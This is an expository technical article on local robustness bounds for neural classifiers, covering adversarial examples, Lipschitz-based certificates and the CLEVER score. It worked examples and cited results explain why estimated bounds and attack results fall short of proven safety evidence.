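# Certified and estimated local robustness of neural classifiers: the CLEVER score and its limits as safety evidence

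## What a local robustness bound says

A neural classifier is a neural network that sorts inputs, such as camera images, into a fixed list of classes. Its local robustness at a particular input is how far that input can move, in some stated measure of distance, before the classifier's answer could change. A local robustness bound gives a number for that distance. Researchers study local robustness because networks with high accuracy on ordinary test images can switch to a different answer after changes too small for a person to see, and developers now put such networks into cars and other machines that can injure people.

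The developer of such a machine may have to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A robustness bound might serve as part of that evidence, depending on what kind of number it is. Researchers compute several kinds and report them all in the same units.

### Scores, margins and distances

For each input x, the network computes one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The margin of the predicted class c over a rival class j is f_c(x) − f_j(x), where f_c(x) and f_j(x) are the scores of the two classes. If "car" scores 7 and "truck" scores 4, the margin is 3. The label changes when the margin against any rival falls below zero. At exactly zero the two classes tie, and authors differ on whether a tie counts as a change, but this doesn't affect the distance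 from x to the nearest label change.

The input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in each colour of an image. A perturbation δ is a list of the same length that is added to the input. Two measures of its size are common in this field. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single value. Both are Lp norms, which define the size of δ as (Σ|δ_i|^p)^(1/p), with L-infinity as the limit as p goes to infinity.

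A radius quoted without its norm is close to meaningless, because the same number allows very different perturbations in L2 and L-infinity. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) note in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation of L2 length 1.0 could change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, ten pixels by 80 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8. An L-infinity limit of 8 levels, about 0.03 on the same scale, allows every pixel to change by up to 8 levels at once. If all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour photograph change by 8 levels, the perturbation has an L2 length of about 12.

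An adversarial example is an input that someone has perturbed, usually by an amount that looks negligible, so that a classifier changes its label. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took an image and a wrong label and looked for the closest valid image, in L2 distance, to which the network would give that label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy recalled in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that on some datasets the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals.

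### The minimal perturbation, and three kinds of number about it

The minimal adversarial perturbation is the smallest change to a given input, in a chosen norm, that changes the predicted class. Its size is the true safe distance at that input. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, note that computing it is NP-hard for all but trivial classifiers, so the running time of every known exact method can grow extremely fast with the size of the network. A common exact method, which *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, uses a verification program to check whether any perturbation within some radius changes the label, then halves the remaining range of radii and repeats. This finds the answer on a small network, but on a large one a single check may never finish.

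Most people instead run an attack, a search algorithm that typically follows the gradient of the classifier's scores. When an attack succeeds, it produces a perturbation that changes the label. The size of that perturbation is an upper bound on the minimum size needed to change the label, and the minimum may well be smaller.

An attack can overestimate the smallest perturbation that changes a network's classification, and the size of the error depends on how the attack searches. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) reports results for three attacks on one network that reads handwritten digits. The average perturbation, as a fraction of the length of the image vector, was 0.20 with the paper's own attack, 0.25 with the method of Szegedy and colleagues, and 1.0 with a cruder single-step attack that used one fixed step size across the dataset. Someone who ran only the single-step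 attack would have thought the network five times as robust as someone who ran the DeepFool attack.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) compared a strong attack with the true minimum distance to a label change, using a digit classifier small enough to verify, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. The attack was run on ten images, targeting each of the nine other digits. For each case, a verifier raised the distance it had proved safe and lowered the distance at which a label change was known, until the two were within 0.001 of each other. In L-infinity it finished 38 of the 90 cases, and the true minimum remains unknown for the 52 that ran out of time. In the finished cases the attack averaged 0.042 and the true minimum 0.038, an average improvement of about 12%. But in many instances across the experiments the true minimum was 30 or 40%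 below the attack's result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum, so a safety argument about a particular input cannot rely on the average.

An upper bound can therefore overstate robustness, so it cannot guarantee safety. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety. Cohen and colleagues note that it shows only that a specific attack was unable to find a perturbation. In their survey *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, Chen and Liu (2022) add that many defences that seemed successful in such tests were later broken by attacks designed specifically for them.

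A guarantee must cover every perturbation up to some distance, including those nobody has tried. It therefore requires a certified lower bound, or certificate, which is a distance within which a proof shows that no perturbation changes the label. A certificate can be valid even if it is far below the true minimum distance needed to change the label. Zero, for example, is always a valid lower bound, but it is useless. A small certificate may therefore mean that the network is fragile at that input or that the proof method is weak.

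An estimated lower bound approximates a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that changes the label, but it has no proof behind it and may be larger than that perturbation. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) introduced one such estimate, the CLEVER score, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It divides the margin by a statistical estimate of how steeply the margin can change near the input. Goodfellow (2018) objected in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." An estimate may still be useful, for instance to compare two networks or to suggest that a better attack remains to be found, but it cannot by itself rule out a label change.

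Any of these numbers can be targeted or untargeted. A targeted bound concerns a change to one chosen class, while an untargeted bound concerns a change to any other class, so the untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted ones. The targeted bound is the weaker claim, but sometimes it is the one that matters. Grese and Pasareanu, in *Verification of the learned model*, give the example of a classifier that predicts whether a driver's reaction time will be slow, medium or fast. A targeted check could prove that no perturbation within some radius changes the label from "fast" to "slow", but the label might still change to "medium" well inside that radius.

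### When the scores are linear

There is one family of classifiers for which all the difficulty disappears. Suppose each score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, f_k(x) = w_k·x + b_k. Let v = w_c − w_j be the difference between the weights of the predicted class and those of the rival. A perturbation δ then changes the margin by exactly v·δ, wherever the input lies. Hölder's inequality limits this change:

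|v·δ| ≤ ‖v‖_q × ‖δ‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm with index q is the dual of the norm with index p. L2 is its own dual, and the dual of L-infinity is L1, the sum of absolute values. For every v some δ turns the inequality into an equality; under L-infinity, it is the one that moves each input value by the full allowance in whichever direction lowers the margin. So the margin can fall by ‖v‖_q per unit of distance and no faster, and

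distance to the boundary = margin / ‖w_c − w_j‖_q.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) contains a short proof for two classes. With more classes, one computes the distance for each rival class and takes the smallest.

If the predicted class leads a rival by a margin of 10 and their weight difference is (3, 4), the boundary between them is 10/5 = 2 away in L2. In L-infinity the distance is 10/7, about 1.43, because both inputs can move by the full amount at once. A second rival with a margin of 6 and a weight difference of (1, 0) has its boundary 6 away in either norm. The second rival has a higher score than the first but a more distant boundary, so a margin alone does not measure robustness. Multiplying all the scores by ten would also increase every margin tenfold without changing any label. Dividing by the norm of the weight difference cancels this rescaling.

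The formula also partly explains why image classifiers are fragile. If the 150,528-value photograph has a margin of 10 and every weight difference is 0.01, the L1 norm of the weight difference is about 1,505. The L-infinity distance is then 0.0066, which is less than two brightness levels out of 255. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same mechanism, in which small contributions from each coordinate add up to more than the margin.

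For a linear classifier, one formula gives a successful attack and proves that no smaller perturbation would succeed. The formula does not hold for neural networks because their gradient varies with the input.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. It uses the function relu(z), which equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and which is a standard building block of neural networks. Class A always scores 2. Class B scores relu(x1+x2) + relu(x1−x2). The margin of A over B is

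g(x) = 2 − relu(x1+x2) − relu(x1−x2).

At the input (0,0), the label is A and the margin is 2. How far can the input move, in L-infinity distance, before the label becomes B?

Let neither input change by more than ε. If both relu terms are positive, they add up to 2·x1, which is at most 2ε. If only the first is positive, the total is x1+x2, again at most 2ε, and if only the second is positive the total is x1−x2, with the same limit. If neither is positive the total is zero. In every case g(x) ≥ 2 − 2ε, so for any ε below 1 the margin stays positive and the label stays A. That proves a lower bound of 1. In the other direction, at (1,0) both relu terms equal 1 and the margin is exactly zero; at (1.01, 0) it is −0.02 and the label is B. The exact minimal perturbation is therefore 1, reached at (1,0). (Other points do equally well, for instance (1,1), and the L2 answer happens to be 1 too.)

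Attack results, certified bounds and estimates can each be compared with the true distance of 1. An attack that moved only x2 would reduce the margin as 2 − |x2| and reach the boundary at a distance of 2, a correct upper bound but twice the true value. An attack that only lowered x1 would not change the margin, however far it went. A proof method that certified 0.5 would give a correct lower bound, though one lower than necessary. An estimate of 1.3 would be wrong, since (1.1, 0) lies within that distance and belongs to B, but a reader could not detect the error from the estimate alone.

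### From one input to a test set

A local robustness bound applies to a single input. To describe a classifier as a whole, researchers usually fix a radius r and report certified accuracy, which Cohen and colleagues define as the fraction of the test set that the classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Suppose a test set has four images, and the network labels the first correctly with a certified radius of 0.9, the second correctly with 0.4, the third correctly with no certificate, and the fourth wrongly with 1.5. Ordinary accuracy is 75%. The fourth image doesn't count toward certified accuracy at any radius because its label is wrong, so certified accuracy is 50% at radius 0.3 and 25% at radius 0.5.

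Accuracy against an attack is an upper bound on the share of test inputs that are both correctly classified and robust, and certified accuracy is a lower bound. Both figures describe only those test inputs. A certified accuracy of 50% does not guarantee any radius for a new image, which needs its own certificate.

As the fourth image also shows, every number described so far concerns only the stability of the label, and a stable label can be wrong. A classifier that gave the same answer to every input would have an infinite radius everywhere. Definitions in the literature can obscure this because some include correctness. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure the distance at which the network's prediction changes, whether or not the original prediction was right, whereas *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) calls a network robust at an input only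 if the true label wins throughout the region. The second definition relies on a human label for the original input and assumes that the label remains true throughout the region.

Some papers report robustness and correctness separately. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026), which studies a network that predicts angles, gives both the share of all test inputs that are certified and correct to within 10 degrees, and the share of certified predictions that are correct. At a radius of 0.15 pixels, the first figure was 95% for one method and 2% for another, while the second was near 100% for every method. The high accuracy of certified predictions was a finding about those models on that data. It had to be measured against known answers, because the proof behind a certificate would have held just as well for wrong predictions.

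## Lower bounds from the steepest slope of the network

The margin of a linear classifier falls at the same rate everywhere, so dividing the margin by that rate gives the exact distance to the boundary. A neural network's margin falls faster in some places than in others, but if the steepest rate near the input is known, dividing the margin by it gives a distance within which the label cannot change. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017) used this result to certify individual inputs in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, and Weng and colleagues based the CLEVER score on it.

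The Lipschitz constant of a function g over a region is the steepest rate at which g changes there, meaning the smallest number L for which |g(x) − g(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖ for every pair of points x and y in the region. A global constant covers every possible input, while a local constant covers only a stated region around one input. Both depend on the norm used to measure the distance between x and y.

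### The theorem and its proof

Write g_j(x) for the margin of the predicted class c over a rival j, and suppose for now that it has a gradient ∇g_j everywhere. Choose a radius R and consider the ball of all points within distance R of x in the Lp norm. Let L_j be the largest value that ‖∇g_j‖_q takes anywhere in the ball, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Then no perturbation changes the label if its size is below

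min( R, smallest g_j(x) / L_j over all rivals j ).

To prove this, take any perturbation δ no longer than R and follow the straight line from x to x + δ. By the mean value theorem, the total change in the margin equals the slope at some point along the way:

g_j(x + δ) − g_j(x) = ∇g_j(x + tδ)·δ, for some t between 0 and 1.

Hölder's inequality, which also gave the linear formula, limits the size of the right-hand side to ‖∇g_j(x + tδ)‖_q × ‖δ‖_p. The point x + tδ lies inside the ball, so the gradient norm there is at most L_j. It follows that

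g_j(x + δ) ≥ g_j(x) − L_j × ‖δ‖_p,

which is positive as long as ‖δ‖_p is below g_j(x)/L_j. The label is safe only if the margins over all rivals stay positive, so the certificate is the smallest of these ratios. For a targeted certificate, one uses the ratio for the chosen class alone.

As in the linear formula, q is the index of the dual norm, so for L-infinity perturbations L_j is the largest L1 norm of the gradient, and for L2 perturbations it is the largest L2 norm.

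Hein and Andriushchenko call each L_j a cross-Lipschitz constant because it belongs to a difference between two scores. Adding separate Lipschitz constants for the two scores gives a valid upper bound on L_j, but it can be much too large. For example, if brightening an image raises the scores for "car" and "truck" equally, the margin between them stays the same even though both scores are sensitive to brightness.

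### Networks with kinks

The proof needs a gradient at every point, but a ReLU network has none where a unit switches on or off. In the toy network, both units switch at the input under study, (0,0). Weng and colleagues extended the theorem to ReLU networks by taking L to be the steepest one-sided slope in any direction, which exists even at these kinks. A straight line crosses only finitely many kinks, so they apply the mean value theorem to each stretch between them. The margin changes by at most L times the length of each stretch, so over the whole perturbation it changes by at most L times the perturbation's length.

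The toy margin is 2 − relu(x1+x2) − relu(x1−x2). Its gradient is (−2, 0) where both units are on, (−1, −1) where only the first is on, (−1, 1) where only the second is on, and (0, 0) where both are off. The L1 norms are 2, 2, 2 and 0. All four cases occur arbitrarily close to (0,0), so the local constant for L-infinity perturbations is 2 at any radius R. If R is at least 1, the theorem gives a certified lower bound of 2/2 = 1, which is the true distance.

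The gradient at the input itself would have been misleading, because PyTorch, a common neural network library, treats the slope of relu at zero as 0 and would return a gradient of (0, 0) for the toy network at (0,0). Kinks can also make such software return a slope that is wrong in every direction. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, give the example of 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), which equals x everywhere and so always has slope 1, but PyTorch computes a slope of 2 at zero. They prove that this second error affects only a set of networks of measure zero, so random weights would almost never produce such a network.

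### Why the radius limits the claim

The bound is capped at R because a local constant describes the function only inside the ball. For the input (−1, 0), both relu units of the toy network are off and the margin is again 2. Both units stay off within an L-infinity distance of 0.4, so the local constant is 0 and the ratio of margin to constant is infinite. The cap limits the certified radius to 0.4. Without it, the theorem would certify the input against every perturbation, even though (0.6, 1.6) belongs to class B.

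A larger ball allows a longer certificate but may include steeper slopes. Once R exceeds 0.5, the ball contains points where a unit is on, and the constant rises to 2. The ratio is then 1, so any R of at least 1 certifies a distance of 1. The true distance is 1.5, reached at (0.5, 1.5). Even an exact Lipschitz constant can therefore give a certificate that is too short. Here, the theorem applies the steepest slope to the entire path, but the margin stays flat up to a distance of 0.5.

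Hein and Andriushchenko choose the R that gives the largest certified radius. They argue that local constants matter most for good classifiers, whose scores should be nearly constant within a class and change sharply between classes. A global constant would reflect those sharp changes even for an input far from them.

"Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation" bounds the local Lipschitz constant L_j for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth version of ReLU. In the L2 norm, the input to a hidden unit with weights u can change by at most R × ‖u‖_2 inside a ball of radius R, which limits the slope of that unit. Combining the limits for all units gives an upper bound on L_j. In the paper's experiments, these local bounds were up to 8 times smaller than bounds from global constants, so the same margin gave a certified radius up to 8 times larger.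 However, the computation required grows quickly with the number of layers.

### Multiplying the layers

A certificate needs either the exact L or a larger number. An overestimate of L makes the certified distance shorter than it could be, but still correct. With an underestimate, the network's classification may change within the certified distance. CLEVER carries this risk because it estimates L from a sample of gradients.

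Multiplying the constants of the layers is the simplest way to get a number that is never below the network's steepest slope. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) proves the rule that makes this work, which is that the constant of two functions applied in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For example, if one function magnifies a change by at most a factor of 3 and the next by at most 5, together they magnify it by at most 15. The constant of a linear layer is its operator norm, the largest factor by which it can stretch a change to its input. In L2 this is the largest singular value of the weight matrix. ReLU has a constant of 1.

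For L-infinity perturbations of the toy network, the calculation takes one line per layer:

- The first layer computes x1+x2 and x1−x2. If each input changes by at most 1, either result changes by at most 2.
- Relu multiplies the bound by 1.
- The last layer subtracts both relu outputs from 2. If each output changes by at most 1, the margin changes by at most 2.

The product is 4, so the certificate is 2/4 = 0.5, half the true distance. The certificate is loose because no single perturbation is the worst case for both linear layers. If each input changes by at most 1, the margin can fall by 4 only if x1+x2 and x1−x2 both rise by 2. But x1+x2 rises by 2 only when both inputs rise by 1, which leaves x1−x2 unchanged. In L2 the product happens to be exact. Each linear layer has norm √2, so the product is 2 and the certificate is 1.

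This kind of loss can build up further in deep networks. Many image classifiers contain residual blocks, which add their input to the output of their inner layers. Luo and colleagues show that a residual block has a constant of at most 1 plus the constant of those layers. If the inner layers have a constant of 1, the bound doubles with every block and reaches about 10^15 after fifty blocks. In transformers, the standard attention layers, which let each part of an input draw on every other part, have no finite global constant because their sensitivity can grow without limit as the input values grow. A certificate for such a network must therefore use a local constant over a bounded region.

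### Computing the local constant exactly

Jordan and Dimakis compute the exact local constant of a relu network by treating each unit as a switch. With every switch fixed on or off, the network is linear and its gradient is easy to calculate. In the toy network the gradient is −a1 × (1, 1) − a2 × (1, −1), where the switches a1 and a2 are each 0 or 1. Checking all four settings gives the constant of 2.

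A network with 60 units has about 10^18 settings, and many of them may be impossible for inputs in the chosen region. Jordan and Dimakis therefore write the search as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Linear inequalities tie each switch to the sign of its unit's input, so the solver searches only settings that some input in the region can produce. It can also rule out large groups of settings without trying each one. Stopping the solver early still gives a valid upper bound on L. Letting the switches take any value between 0 and 1 also gives a valid upper bound, and it turns the search into a much faster linear program.

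Exact answers made it possible to measure how far other methods overestimate the steepest slope. One experiment used networks with 60 units, trained to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, and covered L-infinity balls of radius 0.1. Another used networks with 70 units, trained on synthetic data, and covered all inputs between 0 and 1.

| Method | Digits: excess over exact L | Digits: time | Synthetic: excess over exact L | Synthetic: time |
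|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed-integer program | 0% | 69 s | 0% | 39 s |
| Linear program | 39% | 0.2 s | 362% | 0.03 s |
| Slope bounds passed from layer to layer (FastLip) | 63% | 0.002 s | 388% | 0.001 s |
| Semidefinite program (LipSDP) | 114% | 21 s | 39% | 2.7 s |
| Product of layer norms | 213% | under 0.001 s | 997% | under 0.001 s |

An excess of 213% means that L is about three times the exact constant, so the certificate is about a third as long as it could be. At 997% it is about an eleventh as long. Part of the excess for the layer product may come from a conversion between norms that Jordan and Dimakis included. The other methods rank differently in the two columns. LipSDP computes a global L2 constant, which probably explains why it did worse on small L-infinity balls around digits than over the whole range of synthetic inputs.

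The exact method took over a minute on average for a network most researchers would consider tiny. Jordan and Dimakis also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee even a rough approximation of L for every ReLU network. The factor by which such an algorithm's estimate may be wrong grows almost in proportion to the size of the network. They do not expect accurate measurements of L to be practical for networks with millions of parameters.

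Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, instead compute an upper bound with a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, then run a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their programs also become intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLU units. To reduce the problem's size, they first construct a smaller network that behaves identically to the original near the input.

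### Networks with a small constant by design

Another option is to design the network so that the fast method works well. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its L2 length, so a layer with orthogonal weights has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to keep weights orthogonal during training, including the Cayley transform, (I + B/2)(I − B/2)^(−1), which produces an orthogonal matrix from any matrix B that equals the negative of its transpose. The training algorithm can change B to any other matrix that meets this condition, and the layer remains orthogonal.

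If every layer except the last has a Lipschitz constant of 1, the product for a rival class j is ‖w_c − w_j‖_2, the norm of the difference between two rows of the last layer's weights. The certificate is then margin / ‖w_c − w_j‖_2, the same formula as for a linear classifier, and computing it takes hardly longer than running the network.

In 2021, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson left the weights unconstrained but included the layer product in training. They gave the network an extra "not certified" class, whose score is the highest that any rival could reach relative to the predicted class within the chosen radius. If this score exceeds that of the predicted class, the network outputs "not certified", and training counts this as an error. The network thus learns large margins and small constants together.

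Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, trained three image classifiers with this method and certified them in L2:

| Dataset | L2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
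| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 0.141 | 57.7% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

The radius for CIFAR-10 is small. A perturbation of that length could change one of the 3,072 values in the image by 36 brightness levels, or every value by about two-thirds of a level. Even so, the network was both correct and certified on little more than a third of the test images. Tobler and colleagues cite a certified accuracy of 78.1% at the same radius for a more advanced network from 2024, though nobody has formally verified the code of the certifier that produced that figure. They suggest that their own simple architecture may lack the capacity to be both accurate and robust on this dataset.

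On the digits, the certifier found 95.74% of predictions, correct or not, to be stable at radius 0.3. Attacks failed to change about 97.5% of all predictions, so at most 1.8% were stable but uncertified. The certifier uses the product of layer norms, the loosest of the methods that Jordan and Dimakis compared. This bound is evidently much tighter on a network trained to keep the product small.

### When the constant comes out too small

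All of these certificates depend on software that computes L correctly. The usual way to compute the L2 norm of a layer with weight matrix M is power iteration, which starts with a random vector v and repeatedly multiplies it by MᵀM. This turns v towards the direction that M stretches most, and the routine then computes the stretch ‖Mv‖/‖v‖. M stretches no vector by more than its norm, so power iteration approaches the true norm from below. Tobler and colleagues point out that power iteration therefore does not guarantee a sound certificate.

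Suppose M doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, so its norm is 2. Starting from (1, 1), power iteration gives 1.58, then 1.96, then 1.997. Stopping at 1.58 would turn a margin of 2 into a certified radius of 1.26 instead of 1. Starting from (0, 1), power iteration would give 1 at every step.

Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces M with MᵀM and repeats the operation on each result. After each step, the square root of the sum of the squared entries is an upper bound on the norm of the current matrix. Taking one more square root for each step completed gives an upper bound on the norm of the original M. For the same example, the bounds are 2.24 before any step, 2.03 after one and 2.001 after two. Stopping early gives a smaller certified radius, but the certificate is still valid.

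Tobler and colleagues also found errors in the code that Leino and colleagues had released. To avoid dividing by zero, the code added a small number to the length of the vector during power iteration, which made the constant too small for layers with small weights. Tobler and colleagues exploited this by taking a digit classifier with no robustness training and repeatedly halving the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the scores unchanged. The software then reported a certified accuracy of 98.42% at a radius of 1.58, but for 8,682 of the test images it had certified, they found perturbations within that radius that changed the label. Another error made the software certify any input whose scores were all equal, at every radius, although such an input lies on the boundary between classes. Rounding could also reduce a tiny constant to zero, and the software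 would then certify everything.

Tobler and colleagues wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks proofs about the code. They used the tool to verify that whenever the program certifies an output, no input within the stated radius produces a different label. The program uses exact fractions rather than rounded decimals, and when it must shorten a number or take a square root, it keeps an upper bound on the result. Its certified accuracy was only 0.01 to 0.22 percentage points lower than that of the unverified software on the same networks. Once the program has computed the constants, it takes about 8 milliseconds to certify each output.

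The proof takes a few standard mathematical facts as given, and the program handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. The proof also assumes exact real arithmetic. A deployed network rounds the result of almost every operation, and the proof does not cover label changes caused by this rounding.

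## How the CLEVER score is computed

Weng and colleagues wanted a robustness score for networks far too large to calculate the steepest slope exactly, including classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They estimated this slope, called the local Lipschitz constant, from random samples, so the score is not a proven guarantee.

Backpropagation, the procedure that supplies gradients during training, computes the gradient of the margin at any one input in a small multiple of the time the network needs to classify it. Finding the point in the ball where the gradient is largest is harder. The ball has as many dimensions as the input has values, which is 784 even for an MNIST digit, so an exhaustive search is infeasible.

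### The algorithm

For a targeted score, the user picks an input x, a rival class j, a norm p, a radius R, a number of batches and a number of samples per batch. The computation then runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of random points from the ball of radius R around x.
2. At each point, compute the gradient of the margin g_j and take its length in the dual norm q.
3. Keep the largest length in the batch and discard the others.
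4. Repeat until there is one maximum for every batch.
5. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to these maxima and read off its right end-point â, the largest value that the fitted distribution allows.
6. Return min( g_j(x) / â, R ).

The last line is the certificate from the Lipschitz theorem with the estimate â in place of the true constant L_j. The untargeted score is the smallest targeted score over all rival classes.

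The fit is used to estimate how far L_j, the maximum gradient length in the ball, lies above the sampled lengths. Using the largest sampled length instead would underestimate L_j unless a sample happened to land on a steepest point, and the resulting distance would be too large.

### Why a reverse Weibull distribution

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. In CLEVER, the random value is Y, the length of the gradient at a random point in the ball. If F(y) is the probability that Y is at most y, then the largest of n independent samples is at most y with probability F(y)^n, because all n samples must be at most y.

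As n grows, the maximum crowds towards the top of the range of Y, so statisticians shift and rescale it to see what shape its distribution takes. The Fisher-Tippett-Gnedenko theorem concerns that shape. If there are numbers a_n > 0 and b_n for which F^n(a_n·y + b_n) approaches a limit that isn't concentrated on a single value, the limit belongs to one of three families. The Gumbel and Fréchet families have no upper limit, and very large values are much more common in the Fréchet family. The reverse Weibull family has a finite upper limit a:

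G(y) = exp( −((a − y)/b)^c ) for y < a, and G(y) = 1 for y ≥ a.

Here b sets how far the maxima typically fall below a, and c controls the shape of the distribution. The maximum of a batch has the same upper limit as a single sample, so a is the local Lipschitz constant.

The fit is meant to estimate the maximum gradient length even when no sample comes near it. Suppose, for example, that the gradient length never exceeds 10, and the probability that a sample comes within z of 10 is (z/10)^10. Only one sample in 1,024 then exceeds 5. In a batch of 1,024, the probability that every sample falls short of 10 by at least z is (1 − (z/10)^10)^1024, which is very nearly exp(−(z/5)^10). The batch maxima therefore follow a reverse Weibull distribution with a = 10, b = 5 and c = 10. A typical maximum is only a little above 5, and the largest value in 500 batches is about 7.4. With a margin of 5, the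 correct bound is 0.5, but the margin divided by the largest sampled length is 0.68. A perfect fit would recover the limit of 10 from the spread of the 500 maxima. Because this extrapolates far beyond the samples, a small error in the fitted shape could change the estimated limit considerably.

Weng and colleagues chose the reverse Weibull family because a network with a finite Lipschitz constant has bounded gradients. They argue that the limiting distribution must therefore have a finite right end-point. Boundedness rules out the Fréchet family but not the Gumbel family. The maxima of a bounded variable can approach a Gumbel distribution if values near the bound are rare enough, for example if the probability of coming within z of the bound shrinks like exp(−1/z).

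The theorem also assumes that a limit exists, which strictly speaking is not true for ReLU networks. Weng and colleagues show why in an appendix on networks with one hidden layer. Each of the U hidden units switches on or off across a flat boundary, and these boundaries divide a d-dimensional input space into at most C(U,0) + C(U,1) + … + C(U,d) regions, where C(U,i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of U. The gradient is constant within each region, so its length can take only finitely many values. With enough samples, every batch would include a point from the steepest region, and the maxima would all be identical. The same reasoning applies to deeper ReLU networks, since fixing which units are on also fixes the gradient. A large network has so many regions that 1,024 samples reach only a small fraction of them, and the gradient lengths look continuous. The reverse Weibull distribution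 is then an approximation, which has to be checked against the data.

### The score of the toy network

For the toy network at (0,0), the margin is 2 and the L-infinity ball is a square. The lines x1+x2 = 0 and x1−x2 = 0 cut the square into four equal parts, the same number the formula gives for two units and two inputs (1 + 2 + 1). The L1 norm of the gradient is 2 in three of the parts and 0 in the fourth.

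Three-quarters of random points therefore give the value 2. A batch of 1,024 points has a different maximum only if they all fall in the flat quarter, which has a probability of about 10^−616. All 500 batch maxima are therefore 2, and with R = 5 the score is min(2/2, 5) = 1, which is the true distance.

The fit is degenerate because all the data are the same number. A narrower distribution always fits such data better, so there is no best one. In these cases, the fitting program that Weng and Zhang (2017) released in *clever.py* falls back to the largest sample, which here is 2. The score is correct without any contribution from extreme value theory, because the steepest region fills a quarter of the ball and sampling finds it at once.

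### Settings and cost

In their 2018 experiments, Weng and colleagues used 500 batches of 1,024 samples with R = 5, or 512,000 gradients for each image and rival class. They measured how long a batch took for three ImageNet networks on one GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card of the period. The last two columns show that time multiplied by the number of batches.

| Network | One batch | 100 batches | 500 batches |
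|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 2.9 s | 5 minutes | 24 minutes |
| ResNet-50 | 5.0 s | 8 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Inception-v3 | 8.9 s | 15 minutes | 74 minutes |

An untargeted score requires repeating the computation for every class other than the predicted one. This would take about 29 days on the same card for one ImageNet photograph and ResNet-50, with 500 batches for each of the 999 other classes. Weng and colleagues computed untargeted scores only for the two datasets with ten classes.

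In the CLEVER paper's experiments, 50 or 100 batches usually gave nearly the same score as 500, but the score for one digit-recognition network kept changing as the number of batches grew. The paper recommends starting with a small number of batches and doubling it until the score stays roughly the same. A stable score suggests that the random error is small, but the score can still be wrong, because larger samples of the same kind can all miss the same steep region.

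### What the released code does

The published algorithm draws points uniformly from a ball of radius R. The sampling program, *estimate_gradient_norm.py* (Weng and Zhang, 2017), differs from it in several ways.

Each L2 sample is offset from the input by a random vector with a length of about 1, multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 3, so the samples reach a distance of about 3, not 5. Their distances from the input are also spread evenly between 0 and 3, whereas almost every uniform sample from a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, half the volume of a ball lies in the outermost 0.02% of its radius. Sampling distances evenly does no harm in principle, because the largest possible gradient is the same for any sampling distribution that reaches every part of the ball. It also places more samples near the input.

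The change of radius matters more because the theorem caps the score at the sampling radius, so samples taken within a radius of 3 cannot support a score above 3. However, *clever.py* divides the margin by the estimate without applying the cap. For the toy network at (−1, 0) with R = 0.4, where every gradient is zero, the published algorithm would return 0.4, but *clever.py* would divide by zero. In the 2018 paper, one digit network has an average L2 score of 3.312. If the released settings produced that average, at least one image scored above the sampling radius, though the code may have changed after the experiments.

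The sampling program also keeps every sample within the valid pixel range, −0.5 to 0.5 in this code, by setting any pixel that falls outside it to the nearest valid value. Most pixels in an image of a handwritten digit are already black, and this step cancels about half of the changes to those pixels. The score therefore covers only perturbations that produce a valid image. This restriction is reasonable, and the Lipschitz theorem still holds under it because the straight line between two valid images passes only through valid images.

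A single run records the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms of the gradient at the same points. *clever.py* uses these to compute scores for L-infinity, L2 and L1 perturbations respectively, so at most one of the three scores comes from points in a ball of the matching shape. This may not matter much for small images. For example, the L2 ball of radius 3 around a CIFAR-10 image contains the whole L-infinity ball of radius 0.054, and the 2018 paper's average L-infinity scores for that dataset were all below 0.015.

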